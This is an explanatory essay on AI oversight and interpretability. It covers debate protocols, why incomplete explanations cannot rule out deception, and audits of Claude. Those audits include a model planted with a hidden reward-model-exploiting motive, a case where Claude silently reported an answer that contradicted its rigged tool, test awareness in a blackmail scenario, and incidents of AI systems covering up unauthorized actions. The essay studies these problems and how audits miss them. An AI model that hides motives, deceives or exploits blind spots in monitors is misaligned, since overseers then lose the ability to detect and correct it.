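In a debate, one debater writes out the whole computation, the other names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The participants can also cross-examine a debater by questioning separate copies of it that can't communicate. If a legal contract becomes ten times as long, the AI systems do a little more than ten times as much work, but the number of passages people must judge doesn't grow. The honest debater wins with this much work even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

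A second theorem covers cases where people disagree. For example, in a review of research on caffeine and learning, a debater might estimate that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks enough people to test the estimate. The number of judgements grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the final result. In the worst case K is about as large as T, and the protocol saves nothing.

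Both theorems require a debater to write out the complete argument in steps that people could judge. A model might have an argument that is short in its own concepts but becomes very long when translated into human concepts, for the same reason that a 10-bit symbol can take a paragraph to define. The debaters would then have to explore the human version without writing most of it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

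Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this kind of exploration can fail. They had people debate physics questions before human judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simplified example uses a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. Neither debater can find those primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them, so the honest debater must guess which half to dispute. The dishonest debater then splits that half again. Reaching the false claim can take around 1,000 correct guesses in a row. After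 one wrong guess, every remaining claim is true, and the judge sees no error.

Judges can't reject every argument that is too large to search, because some honest arguments are just as large. A dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument contains an error without saying where. In the factoring example, the judge might be able to tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, because checking the proof behind the quick test is much easier than finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference for the physics questions they studied.

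They also give a general recipe for these arguments. The dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right, but has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many such choices, the debater has probably assumed several false claims without knowing which ones, and can use them to support the wrong answer.

Even honest arguments were hard to judge. Two partly expanded examples already had about 30 claims each, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of the lowest-level claims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions lack an argument of either kind.

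### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 reply to this problem, the opponent estimates probabilities instead of trying to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she says is wrong and must state whether it is too high or too low.

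Suppose Alice knows that one of 100 claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 99 percent. Alice will almost certainly choose a true claim, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If Alice hides an error in the same way at the next level, Bob's estimate will be off by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw from both debaters.

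But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If Alice's conclusion needs all 100 claims and all of them are true, Bob can still estimate that exactly one is false. His estimate implies that the conclusion is false, although each of his 100 probabilities is off by only one percentage point.

To guarantee that an honest Alice can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its true value, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Smaller values of ρ mean more stable arguments:

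- **All 100 claims must be true:** ρ = 100, because changing one claim at random affects each with probability 1/100 but always overturns the conclusion.
- **A majority of studies must support a drug, and two thirds do:** ρ = 4, because overturning the majority means changing a quarter of the supporting studies.

A flaw in the original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the researchers corrected in a July 2026 revision. The theorem still protects against false arguments when stability fails, but people may have to give up true arguments that are too delicate. Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. Another limitation is that the computation the proof allows Bob grows with 2^(3q) for q claims at each step, a factor of about a billion for even ten claims.

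*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice states which supporting claims are true, and Bob either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors or chooses a claim to dispute. For example, suppose Alice claims that two thirds of papers support a conclusion when a majority don't. At least a quarter of the papers Alice lists must then not support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by picking a listed paper at random. If Alice instead claims the support of 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob wins by pointing this out.

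For an argument with d levels, Bob finds a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d on each attempt, so about ρ^d attempts are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. With 99 papers at each of three levels and ρ = 4, ρ^d is 64, while the tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. When every claim has to be true, ρ equals the number of claims at each step, so finding a flaw takes about as many queries as there are claims at the bottom of the tree. Someone has to do this work, but it can be a debater instead of the judge, as in doubly-efficient debate.

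Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) observe in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show that a checker needs only one prover if the same condition holds, meaning that the result doesn't change when a small share ε of the human answers are wrong. One version needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε, or about 100 times a constant if ε is 1 percent. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because when the result depends on every answer, the checker has to check them all.

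There is much less evidence about how well debate works in practice. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most experiments with positive results withheld reference material from the judge, which created an artificial need for help. The paper adds that a liar can still win by being more convincing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

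### Checking what a state represents

An interactive proof could in principle confirm that a model's arithmetic turns a given prompt into a given internal state. But nobody doubts the arithmetic. People want to check claims such as "this state represents Texas", which is too vague for any of these protocols. It could mean at least three things:

| More precise claim | How to check one case |
|---|---|
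| A network can rebuild the state from the description with an FVE of at least 0.7 | Calculate the reconstruction error |
| A certain probe detects Texas in new states with 95 percent accuracy | Have a person label the prompt |
| Replacing this part of the state with the one for California changes the model's answer to match | Run the model again |

The bottom level of each version can be checked, but the checks show different things. A description can pass the reconstruction test even if most of its sentences are false. The probe test requires correct labels, which people don't have for a hidden theft from the vault. The replacement test needs little human judgement and shows that the model uses the information, but only on the prompts researchers try.

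Random checks work well for claims about what usually happens. If at least 1 percent of prompts don't show the predicted effect of replacing Texas, a random sample of 300 prompts will include at least one of these failures about 95 percent of the time. A claim that a state *never* affects the model's answers about weapons is much harder to check, because a single exception makes it false. Random prompts would almost certainly miss an exception that depends on a 100-character password, and an opponent could point it out only if they could find the password.

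Researchers can prove some claims about all the states in a region mathematically instead of sampling states. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on a dictionary's error this way, and used the proof-checking program Lean to verify the theorems behind their method. This makes the limits trustworthy, but it doesn't show that people have named the dictionary's features correctly.

People also have to agree on which results would justify the word "represents". Suppose one debater claims that a state represents the model's belief that it is being tested, while the other claims that it represents only artificial-looking text, the alternative that Šekrst and Geld raised. The second debater could propose an artificial-looking prompt from an ordinary user that clearly isn't a test, and a realistic prompt that the model has good reason to think is a test. The two claims predict different results, so the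 judge could compare them by running the model, without reading a complete explanation of the state. If neither debater can find prompts that separate the two claims, the judge can't tell whether any exist.

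## What an incomplete explanation can and cannot establish

Every explanation of a large model that people have time to read leaves out most of the model, but this doesn't make it false. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) calls a description incomplete if it omits a feature of the thing it describes, and incorrect if it states that an existing feature is absent. For example, a street map that doesn't show a city's sewers is incomplete, but it would be incorrect if it stated that the city had none.

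An auditor might read fifty descriptions of a model's internal states and find no mention of deception. Whether that justifies reporting "no deception" depends on how often the descriptions would mention deception if it were present.

### Presence and absence

The claim "the model represents that somebody is testing it" is true if even one state represents this. If an explanation covers 70 percent of the variance in such a state and correctly says that the state represents testing, the claim holds whatever the other 30 percent contains.

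An incomplete explanation cannot establish that "nothing in the model aims to deceive", because an exception could be in the unexplained 30 percent. The claim also covers every layer, every token and every possible input. Qwen2.5-7B produces 28,000 states for one conversation of 1,000 tokens, and its published autoencoder describes states from only one of its 28 layers.

Even for one state, a mention and an omission have very different weight as evidence. Suppose that 1 percent of states encode an intention to deceive. A translator mentions deception for 30 percent of those states, and also, by mistake, for 1 percent of the others. For 100,000 states, the numbers are:

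| | Text mentions deception | Text doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| State encodes deception | 300 | 700 |
| State doesn't encode it | 990 | 98,010 |

A mention of deception raises its probability from 1 percent to 23 percent, which justifies investigating. An omission lowers it only from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. If the translator detected 99 percent of deceptive states instead of 30 percent, an omission would lower the probability to about 0.01 percent. An omission can therefore support a claim that deception is absent only if the translator's detection rate is known to be high.

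The fraction of variance explained doesn't supply that rate. Suppose a state has a total variance of 1, and one number, which tracks the topic, accounts for 0.70 of it. Another number is a flag that equals 1 in one state out of 1,000 and 0 in all the others, so its variance is about 0.001. A text that conveys the topic exactly and nothing else has an FVE of 0.70. Now suppose that the later layers decide whether to delete a file by calculating:

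0.1 × topic + 50 × flag

The topic contributes 0.1² × 0.70 = 0.007 to the variance in the decision, and the flag contributes 50² × 0.001 = 2.5. The flag therefore accounts for 99.7 percent of the variance in the decision, although it accounts for only 0.1 percent of the variance in the state.

A number's variance measures how much it changes from one state to the next, but its importance depends on what later layers do with it. Rare events, such as a model acting on an aim once in 1,000 conversations, also have low variance, however much they matter when they happen.

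Scores based on how well the model still predicts text have a similar weakness. Bushnaq pointed out in 2024 that most papers on sparse autoencoders reported the lost performance on a scale that made it look small. A dictionary that captured only half, or a tenth, of a model's features might change the prediction loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model with an implanted backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. In that case, an auditor could read any number of explanations without finding the trigger.

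### What the audits of Claude found

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used natural language autoencoders to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the autoencoders' explanations referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the first word that could plausibly have suggested it. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

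They then counted the languages named in the explanations for five such conversations, each of which switched to a different language. The explanations named the language of the eventual answer long before the answer began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The autoencoders often invent details, but if they had invented these mentions, the languages would have varied more.

The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good support for a claim of presence, because the explanations led to a prediction about something outside the model that anyone with the data could check.

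In another case, the researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude worked out the answer before it called the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of dictionary features supported this. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers inferred from this that Claude noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

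The second inference is weaker than the first because it relies on what was absent from the earlier explanations. The same team's work on test awareness shows how risky that is.

To measure test awareness, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and had the autoencoder explain the state at each one. They counted a response as test-aware if any of its 50 explanations referred to a test or benchmark. Another model graded the explanations and agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of a sample of 186.

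One of the tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer in a simulated company after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected any suspicion. This is partly because the tokens were sampled at random, and the written suspicion takes up only a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. But the explanations for tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it either. Since explanations can omit a suspicion that Claude is writing down at that moment, they can also omit a plan to deceive.

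In most of the other tests, the autoencoder flagged test awareness more often than Claude expressed it in writing. It counted more than 5 percent of responses as test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 Claude never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. The rate was below 1 percent for ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. In 50 internal coding sessions, the autoencoder flagged two instances, both in conversations about designing evaluations.

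Nobody can look up what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should have affected the belief:

- They added a direction associated with being tested to Claude's internal states, or subtracted it. In all six evaluations where they tried this, adding it increased measured awareness and subtracting it reduced awareness.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from somebody who had just run the measurement in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

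These results support using the measure to compare evaluations. It still isn't a probability, because explaining 100 tokens instead of 50 could raise the percentage, but not lower it, without any change in the model. The rewritten prompts don't rule out the alternative that Šekrst and Geld proposed, since a more realistic prompt also looks less artificial.

### Searching for a hidden motive

The researchers also tested the autoencoders on a model with a motive they had planted. They started from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One bias favoured recipes containing chocolate, and another penalised advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to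 hide that it was doing so.

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to work out what connected the odd behaviours. It could question the model and, depending on the experiment, search the training data or look at the model's states through an autoencoder or a sparse dictionary. It succeeded if its report showed that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

Without the training data, agents won between 12 and 15 percent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 percent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The sparse dictionary had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found an explanation that described this as a known reward-model bias.

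The autoencoder's own training text didn't mention the fictional study. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so it already had the relevant knowledge, and training taught it to put some of that knowledge into words. The autoencoder was no help to agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, since they searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost immediately.

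Claiming that a model has no hidden motive requires knowing how often an audit would detect one, and on this benchmark that rate is low. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a hidden motive like this one, and an audit that detects such motives 13 percent of the time finds nothing. If such audits never raise false alarms, the chance of a hidden motive falls to 8.8 percent.

Repeating the audit helps only if the failures are independent. Twenty independent audits would all miss the motive about 6 percent of the time. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a later layer of the same model, its explanations often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Twenty audits at that layer would probably all miss the motive for the same reason.

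### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation that captures a model's reasons should help people predict its answers to new questions. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark to measure this, with yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power-seeking by AI systems. The questions have no objectively correct answers, because knowing the correct answers could help someone predict the model without understanding it. If the questions were about calculus, for example, a calculus lesson would help someone predict a competent model's answers without revealing anything about the model.

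Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. The test questions include phrases that don't appear in the training questions. GPT-4 received ten similar questions with the model's answers and an explanation of each answer, then estimated how likely the model was to say yes to a new question. It didn't receive an explanation for the new question, because that could have revealed the answer. In the control condition, it received the same kind of examples without explanations.

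Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation:

- the model's own step-by-step account of its reasoning;
- a similar question to which the model gave a clearly different answer;
- the attention the model paid to each part of the question;
- scores from integrated gradients, another method for estimating how much each word mattered.

Averaged over all topics, none of the explanations beat the control, but results varied by topic. For example, with Vicuna-7B, examples with different answers reduced the prediction error on harmful requests from 0.11 to 0.08, while the model's own accounts increased the error on moral dilemmas from 0.08 to 0.11. GPT-4 could use good explanations, since its predictions improved when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be true.

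Mills and colleagues studied two small models, and current models explain themselves better. Explanations did improve prediction in the 2026 experiments by Mayne and colleagues, but the new cases were all close variants of the explained one. Together, the two studies suggest that a short explanation can help predict cases very close to the one it explains, but they give little reason to rely on it for less similar cases.

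Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated natural language autoencoders on five tests of known facts. Scores generally rose during training, though on one test Opus 4.6's score rose only from 83 to 86 percent. A model that had read the full input would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better suited to comparing autoencoders than to showing that auditors need them.

### Should researchers aim for complete explanations?

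Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should put fewer resources into reverse-engineering networks. An advanced model takes up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, less than a kilobyte. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, somebody could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job.

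They also argue that compression loses rare cases, which are often where the risks are, and they consider the record of the past decade poor. For example, a months-long study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, found a group of neurons that seemed to handle one task. Those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

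Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. For example, researchers can find a pattern associated with honesty and strengthen it.

The contrast between a terabyte-sized model and a one-paragraph explanation is a much weaker objection to explaining a single behaviour, because that explanation can be far shorter than one of the whole model. The objection that a summary can miss rare cases is harder to answer, but it applies to the critics' own proposal too. A pattern that tracks honesty on every prompt researchers have tried is also a summary, and it may fail on the prompt that matters.

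Their article was partly a reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for more work on interpretability in April 2025 and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Other researchers also still hope for a full account. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further than Amodei in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He had earlier found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of an image model called InceptionV1. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

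*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related Goodfire study of language models. In that study, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 percent, and automatically written explanations could predict when neurons would fire.

If these results hold up, the parts of a network are much easier to describe than Hendrycks and Hiscott expected. The complete description would still be very long, since it has to cover each neuron and how it works with the others. Explaining most neurons also wouldn't be enough to show that a network lacks a particular mechanism. The 2.9 percent is an average, and a mechanism that matters in one conversation out of 1,000 would barely affect it.

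Two of the leading interpretability teams have chosen narrower goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress. Their motivating example is Anthropic's attempt to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being in a test. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concluded that simple steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal states, had worked better than more complex methods. Such steering doesn't require an explanation of how the model recognises a test.

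Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how networks compute. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is the need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

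Incomplete explanations suit investigations of such incidents because the investigators know what the model did, know roughly where to look, and are looking for something that was present at the time. Monitoring is more demanding. When a monitor raises no alarm, the model carries on, so in practice people treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Narrower goals therefore don't remove the objection about rare cases, and a monitoring team still has to plant known problems and measure how many its tools miss.

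### What the law asks for

Some laws give people a right to an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them. Amodei notes that AI is kept out of some assessments because the law requires those decisions to be explainable. A law that required a complete explanation would rule out every large model.

The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Its Recital 71 gives people a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal effects for them. Sarkar calls this a bold statement of principle, but finds it weak and underspecified. A recital is also only a guide to interpreting the law. The binding text, in Article 15, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved".

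In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what those words require. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. It could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

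On this reading, a complete trace of the computation would fail the legal test, while a short, incomplete explanation could pass it. Suzuki and Wang want regulators to assume explanations are always incomplete, which is compatible with the court's interpretation. Other laws are similar. The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to "the main elements of the decision taken". The French Digital Republic Act, as Sarkar describes it, is clearer than Recital 71 about an explanation's minimum contents, which include the data used and its source.

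People also accept incomplete explanations from one another. In one of Sarkar's examples, an employee explains that they are late because the bus didn't come and they had to walk. The explanation leaves out nearly everything about the employee's morning, but it answers the employer's question.

An explanation can still be too short to be honest. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was 28,000 euros, and that it would have approved the loan at 32,000. The bank or a regulator can check this claim about one decision by running the model again with the higher income. The claim may be true even if the model also lowered the applicant's score for living in a poor district.

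An applicant may want to know whether the model discriminates, but no explanation of a single decision can show that it doesn't. Sarkar cites legal scholars who object that a right to explanation leaves individuals to challenge bad decisions themselves, and that even full disclosure of the data and the model's constants may not reveal bias.

A regulator can get better evidence by running the model on many pairs of applications that differ only in the district. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs all get matching decisions, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that changing the district alters the decision for fewer than about one applicant in 1,000. The test shows only that such cases are rare, but it doesn't depend on an explanation of the model.
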